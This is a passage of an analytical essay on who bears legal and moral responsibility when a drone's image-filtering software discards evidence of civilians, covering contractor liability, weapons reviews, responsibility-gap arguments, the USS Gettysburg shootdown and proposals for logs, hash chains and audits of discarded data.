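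On the claim against the government, the court found it irrelevant whether the Navy had acted carefully or negligently. It also treated the tracking and identification of an aircraft as combatant activities, so a drone's search for launchers would almost certainly count as one. On the claim against the manufacturers, it reasoned that during combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to those against whom the military directs force, and that allowing a lawsuit against suppliers would create such a duty.

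For more than thirty years, this made American suppliers of targeting equipment look very safe from lawsuits. The U.S. Supreme Court weakened that protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A Taliban operative employed by a Fluor subcontractor on an American base in Afghanistan had blown himself up and killed five people. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him. The court voted six to three to let an injured soldier's suit proceed, because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct the soldier complained of.

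The judges relied on an older case, *Boyle*, about a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. *Boyle* protects a supplier from claims over a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers they entailed. In the yard, the result would depend on how the filter came to delete people:

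| How the filter came to delete people | Would *Boyle* protect the company? |
|---|---|
| The army ordered it to delete every tile without a military object, and the company warned that this would remove people | Probably |
| The army gave the same order, and the company knew the danger but kept quiet | Probably not |
| The army required it to find 90 percent of launchers and left deletion to the company | Probably not |
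| The army bought a standard product | Generally not |

The third row resembles an example from *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner of a certain cooling capacity and leaves its construction open. If state law requires a safety feature, the maker can add it without breaking the contract. Similarly, a company could have kept the tiles with people in them and still found 90 percent of the launchers. Software contracts that specify results and leave the method open therefore give the supplier less protection than it may expect.

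It remains unclear whether *Koohi* survives. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) finds that *Hencely* has overtaken the tests of several appeal courts, including those for the District of Columbia and the Third Circuit. The *Koohi* court protected the Aegis makers without asking whether the government had approved the alleged defects, which is hard to reconcile with *Hencely*. But a court could keep the other idea in *Koohi*, that combatants and their suppliers owe no duty of care to the people they fire at. The families could answer that the force was directed at a launcher and that the nine were bystanders. But the airliner passengers in *Koohi* were not enemies either, and their relatives still lost.

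Three justices dissented in *Hencely* because such trials could expose secret documents and put commanders' wartime decisions before a jury. On-board software carries this risk because a company will naturally blame the army's settings, which the army may refuse to disclose. Congress could restore the old protection by statute, as it has done for contractors in atomic weapons testing.

Even without these defences, the families would have to prove that the people were visible in the original footage and that the filter removed them, and the filter destroyed the best evidence of both. An expert could run the same version of the filter on similar scenes, but only if the company still has that version and a court orders the company to hand it over. Families abroad would also need an American court to agree to hear their case, perhaps under foreign law.

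Just Security doubts that designers will answer for such errors, because they may be indemnified or because the flaw never appeared in testing. With an indemnity, someone else pays the company's bill, so the families can still recover money. But if careful testing would have missed the flaw, the company may not have been negligent at all. That defense looks weak for a filter with no label for people, since anyone who read the list of labels would have noticed the omission.

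### Is the filter a means of warfare?

A lawyer might have read the list before the drone flew. Article 36 of the Protocol, which the ICRC reproduces, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It is debatable whether a sensor filter counts as one of these.

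The broad view starts from the article's purpose. The ICRC applies the obligation to all new weapons, means and methods, and The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* says it covers weapons in the widest sense and how forces use them. In the yard, the filter determined whether the commander could know about the nine people, which arguably mattered more to them than the type of missile. On this view, a state should review the filter as well as the missile.

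On a narrower view, a filter does not need a weapons review because it injures nobody. Commanders also rely on maps, binoculars and weather forecasts, and lawyers do not review those as weapons. If every program that informs an attack needed a review, lawyers would have thousands to examine and would probably examine none of them properly. Almost any filter would pass anyway, because there is always some lawful use for it, such as counting trucks. The danger comes from relying on the filter for a strike, and Article 57 already governs that decision.

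The narrow view is right that the code alone settles very little, but that is a reason to review the code together with its use. The same filter could fall outside Article 36 while it updates a map and come under it once an army uses its reports to approve strikes. An army would need to ask again whether Article 36 applies whenever it connects a database of stored labels to targeting.

A review could do more than pass or fail the filter. According to the ICRC, the reviewing authority may require modifications or restrict how forces use a weapon. Here the authority could have required a label for people, or ruled that in populated areas the filter's reports must never be the only evidence of who is present. Either would have taken little effort, and the second would have given the commander the information she needed.

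Retraining makes it hard to decide when a system should be reviewed again. According to The Strategist, the ICRC holds that a change affecting the use of an approved weapon triggers a new review. The Cove says academics still debate whether this also applies to decision-support software that engineers update, retrain or replace, and recommends that Australia define when a new review is due. Khachatryan goes further, calling for recurring reviews of every military AI system, signed by legal, technical and operational authorities. A single model updated every six days would need about sixty full reviews a year if every update required one. A sensible rule would reserve full reviews for changes that affect civilians, such as a removed label, a new type of terrain or a shorter time before deletion.

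The duty is less certain for states outside the Protocol. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) argues that Article 36 merely codifies a customary duty to carry out one's existing obligations in good faith, which would also bind non-parties such as the United States and Israel. Khachatryan observes only that non-parties often conduct similar reviews. This practice alone doesn't show that they feel legally bound.

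If a party to the Protocol had to review the filter and didn't, it broke the treaty before the drone took off, whether or not anyone died. No prosecutor could charge a person with that omission under the Rome Statute, and the families couldn't claim money for it under the Protocol. The omission would mainly be useful as evidence in a claim against the state, because a review that would have found the missing label is a precaution the state could have taken.

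## Whether anyone can be blamed for an error nobody saw

A court could acquit everyone involved in the nine deaths in the yard, and some of them might still deserve moral blame. The engineer who drew up the list of labels without including one for people is a fairly obvious candidate.

In a harder version, the list does include people, and the filter found them in 98 of 100 test scenes. On the evening of the strike, the awning casts a striped shadow over the nine sleepers, which lowers their scores. The filter discards their tiles, and 20 minutes later the recorder overwrites the video, leaving no way to see the error. Nobody had seen this error before. Some philosophers argue that nobody is to blame in such a case.

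### The argument for a gap

The argument goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, wrote about machines that learn. In short:

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise.
2. When a machine learns its behaviour, nobody can predict or control everything it does.
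3. So if it causes harm and nobody was careless, no person is to blame.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for cancer cells where no experienced pathologist is available. Its makers tuned it to avoid telling sick patients that they are healthy, which causes more false alarms. Matthias thinks it is unjust to hold the programmer responsible for those false alarms if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so he wants moral and legal ways to deal with the gap in responsibility.

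Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches the stricter conclusion that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody answerable for the deaths it causes. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. He argues that the programmers aren't to blame, because they either warned the army of this risk or could not have predicted the attack. The commander isn't to blame either, because he did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Yet Sparrow holds that in war someone must be answerable for each death, and that the relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were.

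A filter isn't a weapon, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another. Sparrow holds that if a thing has little or no autonomy, any responsibility lies with the person who put it in place. A program that scores tiles seems to fit that description. But he also describes a fighter pilot who sees only icons that a computer has made from radar data, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the icons are wrong. The commander who approved the strike on the yard was in much the same position as that pilot.

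In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) distinguishes software that helps commanders observe from software that suggests what to do. The filter belongs to the first group, but it removed the best reason not to strike when it discarded the data showing the sleepers.

### What someone could foresee

The first premise doesn't specify how precisely a person must foresee the harm. We blame a drunk driver who hits a cyclist even though he couldn't have known which cyclist he would hit. Sparrow takes a similar view of artillery, since an officer who orders fire accepts that some shells will land off target. The sceptical reply in Galliott and Forge is that writers often stretch the conditions for responsibility too far, and requiring someone to foresee this particular awning and shadow would be a good example.

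Anyone who read the filter's test report could foresee that it would sometimes filter out people. Matthias objects that a statistic can't rule out a particular error and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. He is right about the particular error, but a commander can know that she should check yards twice without knowing which yard the filter will get wrong.

The second premise is true of the score, since the software learned from examples how to score a shape under an awning, but it is false of the deletion. People chose the settings that throw away low-scoring tiles and overwrite the video after 20 minutes. They could foresee, without knowing anything about neural networks, that nobody would be able to find the filter's mistakes.

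| | Blame for losing the nine people | Blame for using a filter nobody could check |
|---|---|---|
| What someone chose | Nothing specific to this yard | To delete whatever the filter rejected |
| What they had to foresee | A low score for people in a striped shadow | Some errors, and no way to find them |
| When they could have prevented it | Only by chance, if a test had included such a shadow | At any time in the months before |
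| What would excuse them | Careful testing | Having no workable way to keep the originals |

Matthias draws this distinction in a footnote about a lift that learns. He writes that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling the lift without a proper warning, but that this is "a different point". Blame of that kind is the main issue for a filter that deletes its input.

The excuse in the last row is sometimes valid. The cancer program exists for places without an expert, so requiring an expert to check its results would defeat its purpose. An army could argue similarly that a filtered report from behind enemy jamming is better than none. But an army, unlike those places, has analysts who could have checked the picture later if the drone had kept it. A memory card that holds a day of compressed video is cheap. The excuse therefore applies when a drone can't carry more storage, but not when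 its buyers never asked for any.

Blame for using the filter still doesn't quite match the harm. Another unit may have flown the same drone over many yards where nobody was sleeping. Its officers deserve the same blame, because they made the same choice on the same information and were lucky. That amount of blame may seem far too little for nine deaths. A gap therefore remains, though a narrower one than Matthias describes, because someone may be to blame for making the filter's errors impossible to find without anyone being to blame for this particular error.

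Societies already accept that nobody is at fault for some accidents, and Matthias points out that they share the cost through taxes and insurance. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to means of fighting that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Routine deletion seems a clearer case of this than machine learning does.

### Many hands

The engineers, the officer who bought the recorder and the commander all contributed to the deaths. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to single out anyone to blame. Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. With many programmers and executives involved, it was hard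 to see which individuals were responsible.

It took all of these contributions to cause the deaths in the yard. The nine would probably have lived if the filter had kept the tiles, if someone had checked the full video in time, or if the commander had sent a second drone. Each contribution still seems small because each person relied on the others.

Suppose an engineer assumed that the footage would be gone in one case out of ten, and that a commander would skip the second look in one case out of ten. He would put the risk that nobody catches a lost person at

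0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

This calculation is correct only if both figures are right and the two failures are independent. The recorder always overwrote its footage, and the commander skipped the second look because nothing in the report suggested that she needed one, so the true risk was much closer to 1. One conversation between the engineer, the buyer and the commander's staff would have shown this. It is fair to blame whoever had the job of arranging that conversation or, if nobody had that job, whoever should have assigned it.

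### The nearest person

An investigation may blame the human operator closest to the event, even if that person had little control. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off pumps that should have kept running. In early headlines, journalists blamed human error, though the designers had decided what the operators could see.

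An operator who never had access to the raw data may still be blamed for an error in processing it. In the Therac-25 accidents, the machine's display showed the technician that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The technician could not have known, and the press blamed the computer. But Elish notes that those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. A strike that kills nine people may be in the news the same evening, when the public may know only that an operator sent a report and that it was wrong.

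Deleting the footage makes it harder for the operator to defend herself. She would have to show that the people never appeared on her screen, and the footage that could prove it is gone. She can therefore become a moral crumple zone, especially if the software asked her to press "confirm". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that requiring an operator in the chain is not a strong enough safeguard by itself, partly because she knows only what the system shows her. If she has to confirm a report without seeing a picture, her name goes on it even though she has almost no control over what it says.

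She can still deserve blame for what she did control. The missing footage doesn't excuse her if she knew that fog had covered the lens and didn't mention it, or if she marked a report as checked when there was nothing to check it against.

### Tracking and tracing

Many states and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

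Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. For the facts, they adapt a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If the fact in question is whether children are present at a target, then:

- if there were no children, the system would not report any
- if there were children, the system would report them.

The filter without a label for people always passes the first part, because it never reports anyone, but it always fails the second. The better filter passes both in most scenes but fails in the striped shadow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that are only probably right, but someone has to decide how reliable such a system must be.

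Being right isn't enough either. They cite software that correctly told wolves from huskies, but only by the snow in the background, much as Shaya's network recognized vehicles by the ground around them.

The reasons can be a designer's or policy-maker's as well as the operator's. An army could therefore claim that its filter responds to the reason for buying it, which was to save bandwidth. That may be enough over the open sea, but over a town the presence of civilians is also a relevant reason, and a filter that ignores people can't respond to it. But the condition applies to the whole system, including its human users, so a system with a poor filter could still pass if the drone stored every frame and an analyst had to look at them all before a strike.

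The tracing condition requires that people can trace what the system does back to a designer or user with "proper moral understanding", a phrase quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, a study of physicians' attitudes to decision software. In the original case of the yard, the engineer knew that the filter ignored people, but perhaps not that commanders would approve strikes based on its reports. The commander knew about the strike but not about the missing label. Neither understood enough to see the danger, so the filter probably fails this condition too.

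Someone who fails these conditions may still be to blame. A drunk driver may have no real control at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue similarly that a pilot should check beforehand whether an automated system will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and the system later leaves him no way to avoid a collision, he may be responsible for it. They also hold that designers must not make such checks impossible. A designer who has the drone delete every rejected tile, without keeping a sample, makes them nearly impossible.

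### What a scout can be asked

A good reply to this is that commanders have always relied on judgements they could not inspect. Matthias himself remarks that we can only infer what other people know from their behaviour and test results. If a human scout overlooked the nine sleepers and reported a launcher in the yard with nobody near it, few people would speak of a responsibility gap.

A filter resembles a scout in that both choose what to report and both make mistakes. The commander can judge either by its record, and she isn't to blame merely for trusting a source that has usually been right. The filter is easier to judge in one respect, because engineers can run it on thousands of stored scenes overnight.

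After the strike, an investigator can ask the scout whether he looked under the awning, how long he watched and whether he heard voices. The scout may lie or misremember, but he may also recall something he never reported. Once the drone has deleted the frames, the investigator has no comparable way to find out what the filter discarded.

A scout sent to find launchers would probably also mention nine people sleeping beside one, even if nobody had told him to report people, because he would understand what the commander was about to do. If he carelessly left them out, he could take some of the blame. Nobody can sensibly blame the filter, so the people who chose and configured it have to answer for its errors if anyone does.

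Questioning helps to discover blame, not to create it. Scouts sometimes die on the way back, and although nobody can question a dead scout, his death doesn't change who was at fault. But armies don't plan to lose their scouts. An army that picked scouts who forgot everything after 20 minutes, when it could have had ones with normal memories, would have to justify that choice. Stored frames are the nearest thing a filter can have to a memory, because engineers can rerun the filter on them.

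### Blame accepted in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose closing the gap by having a person of sufficiently high standing agree beforehand to accept responsibility for an autonomous system, which they call a "blank check". For the filter, a general might accept responsibility for whatever it misses.

Sparrow worries that this kind of solution punishes officers for things they could not control. Consent removes part of that unfairness, because a general who has read the error rates and signed anyway can't complain if she later has to explain the deaths in public or resign. Her signature makes her accountable for the filter's mistake, but if she wasn't careless, she isn't guilty and it would be wrong to imprison her for it.

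This helps the relatives, because they get a named person who is obliged to respond. They may still not get the reasons Sparrow thinks they are owed, since the general can't explain an error that left no trace. A blank check could even do harm if it ended the inquiry, because the general might resign while the same filter remained in use over other towns.

Her acceptance therefore means much more if she knows what the filter deletes and has the power to take it out of service. If she must sign and can't refuse the filter, the army has only chosen in advance who will be blamed for errors she had little power to prevent.

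## Records, investigations and past misidentifications

A general who accepts responsibility in advance still can't tell the relatives what happened unless someone can reconstruct it. The U.S. Navy was able to reconstruct, at least partly, how one of its cruisers shot down a Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. The equipment was conventional automation, not AI, but the crew treated missing data as evidence, which is an easy mistake to make with any software between a sensor and a person.

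### Two jets labelled "unknown"

The cruiser USS Gettysburg commanded air and missile defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On the evening of 21 December, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. In the early hours of 22 December, several F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier.

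A friendly aircraft can identify itself to a cruiser mainly through a transponder that answers coded radio queries from the ship's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, and through position reports it sends over Link 16. Both systems had been unreliable for weeks, and according to Marine Corps Times, Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a list of intermittent IFF faults from the investigation, including out-of-date replies on the display and replies that the system failed to match with tracks from other ships.

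The crew also had less radar information than usual. They had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on an early-warning plane overhead was having problems. While the jets were returning, a new watch took over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew directs the ship's weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know about the IFF malfunction. People on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

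The jets therefore appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The cruiser fired two missiles within about a minute. The first destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second missed another jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's crew tracked a third jet but didn't fire at it.

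The lawyer on the strike group's staff was the first there to notice something wrong, seeing friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even then, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes.

A missing IFF reply is evidence of a threat only if the system works. Suppose, for illustration, that of 2,000 contacts approaching the ship, 100 are missiles, which never reply, and 1,900 are friendly aircraft. If a working system shows replies from 99 percent of the friendly aircraft, 19 of them will appear without a reply, along with all 100 missiles. A contact with no reply then has about an 84 percent chance of being a missile. If the system is broken and shows no replies at all, that chance is only 5 percent, the same as for any contact. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false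 belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

### Whom the Navy blamed

The investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes their judgment that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They wrote that he had lost track of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it. They also criticized people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* adds that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

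Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, included himself among those at fault. "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated," he wrote, referring to the strike group's equipment and proficiency. Such an admission is rare, and the facts support it, because the cruiser's captain didn't control most of the circumstances that limited its preparation. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut their planned ten-day exercise together to two days, and the cruiser took no part in planning the strike.

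A Navy official told reporters that the identification friend or foe (IFF) problem affected ships "across the board", not just cruisers, and the service has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis air defence system. But the public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three other causes: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and too little cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention IFF, Link 16 or software. The Aviationist describes the IFF malfunction but writes in the same article that no mechanical failures contributed.

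Elish's "moral crumple zone" fits this summary rather well but the full investigation less well. The investigators described the faults at length and still blamed the captain, because they thought he could have understood the condition of his equipment and made up for it. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain who accepted software with a fleet-wide identification fault. Navy officials had only praise for the companies correcting it.

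Captain Justin Hodges handed over command of the cruiser on 30 January 2025. Officials said the change was on schedule, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), and Hodges had served a standard two-year tour. News reports often say the Navy "relieved" him, a word that naval officers use for routine handovers as well as dismissals. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses it in the routine sense and doesn't mention the shootdown. By contrast, when the Truman hit a merchant ship two weeks after the handover, the Navy removed the carrier's captain and cited a loss of confidence.

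The Navy may have punished Hodges or others in some other way, but it blacked out names and penalties in the published version. "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," a senior official told reporters. The aircrews had complained that nobody seemed accountable, and Marine Corps Times reports that this was one reason their accounts had leaked onto social media. So the records were good enough for the Navy to reach detailed findings, but the public and anyone outside the Navy with a claim got only part of them.

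Even so, the investigators could judge the captain's decision against "the totality of information" available to him, because they could find out what that information was. They knew how long Link 16 had been down and which faults the IFF system had shown, and the crews of both jets had survived and could describe what they saw. In the yard case, the nine witnesses are dead and the drone has overwritten the video, so no investigator could say what the commander would have learned by requesting the video.

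### When the recording contradicts the crew

Recorded sensor data can also show that operators made a mistake. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that they believed was descending towards their ship. The ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing steadily, as an airliner leaving the nearby airport would. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could therefore separate what the radar had measured from what the crew had told each other under stress. It attributed the error mainly to the crew rather than the equipment, though the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Without the recording, investigators would probably have suspected a radar fault, because the crew's accounts were sincere and consistent.

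During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The board also cited the Patriot crew's training and procedures and a probable failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. It therefore traced the causes to several groups of people, including those who had set the criteria.

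It could do this because the criteria were written down, so an investigator could compare them with the Tornado's flight path and see why the label had appeared. A neural network has no such list of criteria, so losing the original data or the exact software version hinders an investigation more than it would have in 2003.

### Drones that never come back

Investigators in these inquiries could examine a ship, a missile battery or a surviving crew. A drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its recorder, and if it has no radio link, nobody receives its data during the flight.

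Russia may have used such a drone in July 2026. Ayeza Areej writes in Homeland Security News Wire that a drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but "apparently no antenna" for contact with an operator. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself all the way. Areej's commentary reports this second-hand, so the claim remains unconfirmed. An antenna could have broken off or burned in the explosion. Even if the drone had none, a person might have chosen its target before launch.

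If the account is right, Ukraine and Russia each hold part of the evidence. Ukrainian engineers may be able to recover software from the chip and find out which objects it could recognize. Russian officers would know who launched the drone and with what instructions. Neither side would have the images from the drone's last seconds unless its memory survived.

The same difficulty can arise with drones that do have a link. Areej also mentions a June 2026 report about ten Ukrainian drones that, according to their developer, lost contact and then used on-board AI to find and attack targets.

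The force that launches such a drone can still keep much of the record at its base. Before take-off, it can store the software version, the list of labels, the threshold, the area in which the drone may attack and the name of the person who released it. This takes a few kilobytes and doesn't require a radio link. Only the pictures have to come from the drone. A drone with a working link could send one small picture just before impact, too late to prevent the strike, but it could show an investigator what the software had mistaken for a target.

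### What a useful log holds

Software engineers use "log" for a running record of what a system did. For a platform that edits, interprets and discards sensor data, a useful one would hold roughly this:

| Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original data from before, during and after each report | Whether the object was there, and who was near it |
| Software version, settings and list of labels | How to run the same software on the same data again |
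| Threshold in force, and who set it | Why the platform didn't report a particular object |
| Time, position and camera direction, with their likely errors | Whether two reports describe the same object |
| Scores of the tiles it discarded | How close a missed object came to the threshold |
| Equipment faults, and who knew of them | Whether the operator had reason to distrust the screen |
| Later human actions | Who opened, changed, forwarded or approved the report |

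The entry for faults is based on the Gettysburg case, where the previous watch's knowledge of the IFF problem would have been more useful than any later analysis. The entry should therefore appear on the next operator's screen as well as in the archive.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Logs of human actions can easily omit what an investigator needs to assess that control. An entry such as "approved, 02:14:07" shows only that someone pressed a button. If the log also shows whether the officer had a picture on her screen and how long she looked at it, an investigator can begin to judge whether she had a real chance to notice the error.

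Most of these entries are small, and the original data takes up nearly all the space. At one byte per score, the scores for 100,000 tiles take up 100 kilobytes, less than an ordinary photograph. One minute of video around a report takes about 34 megabytes at the rate of the old Predator link, so 170 reports need about 5.7 gigabytes if none of the minutes overlap.

A high-definition camera produces nearly 750 megabits of uncorrected readings per second at 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second, enough to fill a 64-gigabyte card in less than 12 minutes. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a minute of compressed video around each report and one uncorrected frame from the moment of detection. The frame takes about 3 megabytes and would let an investigator check whether noise removal or compression had changed how the object looked.

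### Rolling storage

With rolling storage, in which new data replace the oldest, how far back an investigator can look is a simple division:

time kept = storage capacity / recording rate

If the platform locks the footage around a report, the recorder can't overwrite it and has less room for everything else. With 170 reports locked, the 64-gigabyte card holds about 29 hours of other video. With 1,089, the number the more sensitive setting in the tile example would produce, it holds about 13 hours. On a day with rough seas or a faulty sensor, false alarms could lock the whole card. Engineers have to decide beforehand whether the recorder should then unlock the oldest footage or stop recording, and either choice can lose footage that someone later needs.

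Locking can't save footage of a vehicle that the software missed. The simplest way to keep that footage is to copy the whole recording after landing. A ten-hour flight at the Predator rate produces about 20 gigabytes. A fleet flying a hundred such missions a day would produce 740 terabytes a year, which fits on about thirty large hard disks.

The disks cost less than the work of moving the files from remote bases, indexing them and protecting them from theft. A small drone may not have the power or weight to spare for a second memory card. An enemy who shoots the drone down may find the card and learn what the army was watching. Encryption reduces this danger because the drone can encrypt the files with a public key while the private key that unlocks them stays at its base.

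### Proving that nobody changed the record

The army that stores the footage is often the organization under investigation, so an outside court or a bereaved family may reasonably ask whether the video is the one the drone recorded. Engineers can use a hash function to detect changes to the video. The function turns a file of any length into a short number, commonly 256 bits long. Changing one pixel produces a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same number.

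The recorder computes a hash *f*ₙ for each new record, then combines it with the previous link in a chain:

*f*ₙ = H(recordₙ)

*c*ₙ = H(*c*ₙ₋₁ followed by *f*ₙ)

Each link depends on all the records before it. If someone alters the fifth record, every link from the fifth onwards changes.

Someone with full access to the log could alter the fifth record and recompute the rest of the chain. To prevent this, the platform has to send its latest link to an outside body during the flight. That takes 256 bits, less than a third of the capacity of one Link 16 time slot. An investigator can later compute the chain from the stored files and compare the result with the link that body received.

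The chain needs very little computing or radio time, but someone has to run the outside body and keep the numbers for years. The files must also stay unchanged, because converting an old video to a newer format changes its hash even if the picture looks identical. Because each record has its own hash, an army can keep some records secret, publish only their hashes, and still prove that the records it does release are genuine. This would have suited the Gettysburg report, whose readers have to take the Navy's word for what was redacted.

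A hash proves only that a record hasn't changed since the recorder computed the hash. If the software sharpened the frame or labelled a bus as an armoured carrier before then, the hash will still match the record. A hash also can't be used to rebuild a deleted frame.

### "Machine-generated GEOINT"

A label on a report can warn readers before they act on it, whereas a log mostly helps after the event. The U.S. National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on intelligence products that software makes without human involvement. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that commanders, the defence secretary and the president should know when a product was made this way so that they can ask further questions.

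The label includes a matrix that shows whether software did the exploitation, the dissemination or both. Software fills in the matrix from information about the product. The agency hasn't published the template, so outsiders can't tell what else the label contains.

This is a good practice, and it would have helped the officer who received "armoured carrier, two sensors". But the matrix, as Whitworth described it, covers the last two stages of the chain. Suppose a drone's software selects one picture over 10,000 others, cleans it and crops it, and an analyst at headquarters then writes a report about it by hand. The report might carry no label, because a person did the exploitation. A reader used to seeing the label on machine-made products could then take its absence to mean that people had handled the data throughout.

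Nor can a label of this kind show:

- whether the report is right, or how often similar ones have been wrong
- what the software discarded
- whether the original image still exists, and until when
- whether a second report comes from the same sensor.

The label could include some of this information if the platform supplied it. With a line such as "original held until 14 March", an officer would know how long she has to check. The label also has to stay with the entry when it is copied. If a clerk or program transfers only the position and object type to another database, later readers will see an ordinary entry.

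Whitworth himself doesn't think disclosure is always enough. He said a human may need to double-check the machine's work for targeting, warning and safe navigation.

### Auditing what the software threw away

Checking each report won't reveal what the software failed to report. McCullough's proposal in his Lieber Institute article would partly address this. He was writing about systems such as the U.S. Army's FIRESTORM, which combines feeds from many sensors and passes the result to weapons automatically. He wants a separate program or a human auditor, outside the targeting software, to compare a sample of the raw inputs with what the software made of them, and the operator to be told the error rate. He doesn't demand perfection. He also points out that people are better at sensing that information is missing, whereas a program works only with the data it has.

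The number of inputs to check depends on how rare the misses are. At the stricter setting B in the tile example, the software reports about 170 of 100,000 tiles and discards about 99,830, among which are 30 missed vehicles. If an auditor draws *n* discarded tiles at random, each missed vehicle has a chance of *n*/99,830 of being among them. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about

1 − (1 − *n*/99,830)³⁰

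An audit of 1,000 tiles has about a 26 percent chance of finding anything. To raise that to 95 percent, the auditor needs to check about 9,500 tiles. At half a minute each, that takes 79 hours, or two weeks for one analyst.

An audit that finds no missed vehicles in 1,000 tiles is weak evidence that the software missed few. By a common statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, or some 300 missed vehicles, compared with the 70 the software found. Even the larger audit would find only about three missed vehicles on average. If it found three, the auditor could conclude only that the total missed was between about 8 and 90, so the software might be finding 90 percent of the vehicles or fewer than half.

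Checking tiles that scored just below the threshold usually finds more missed vehicles for the same effort, because many misses are ordinary vehicles in poor light or partly behind a tree. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring discarded tiles contain 12 of the 30 missed vehicles. An analyst could find all 12 in a day, and the commander would see directly how many more vehicles a lower threshold would have caught.

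The other 18 vehicles scored lower, some perhaps near zero, because they were under camouflage nets or of a type the engineers had never shown the software. These misses should worry a commander most, since no reasonable change of threshold would recover them. A further random sample of 1,000 from the remaining tiles has only about a 17 percent chance of containing any of these 18. The auditor will therefore usually find only the 12, and must not report 12 as the total missed. If the random sample does contain one vehicle, it represents about 99 in the estimate, which raises the total to 111. A stable estimate therefore requires samples from many missions.

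McCullough's separate program could speed this up. Suppose a second detector goes through all the discarded tiles and flags 60 percent of the missed vehicles and 1 percent of the empty tiles. An analyst could check the roughly 1,016 flagged tiles in a long day and would find 18 missed vehicles. This works only if the second detector makes different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if both learned from the same images.

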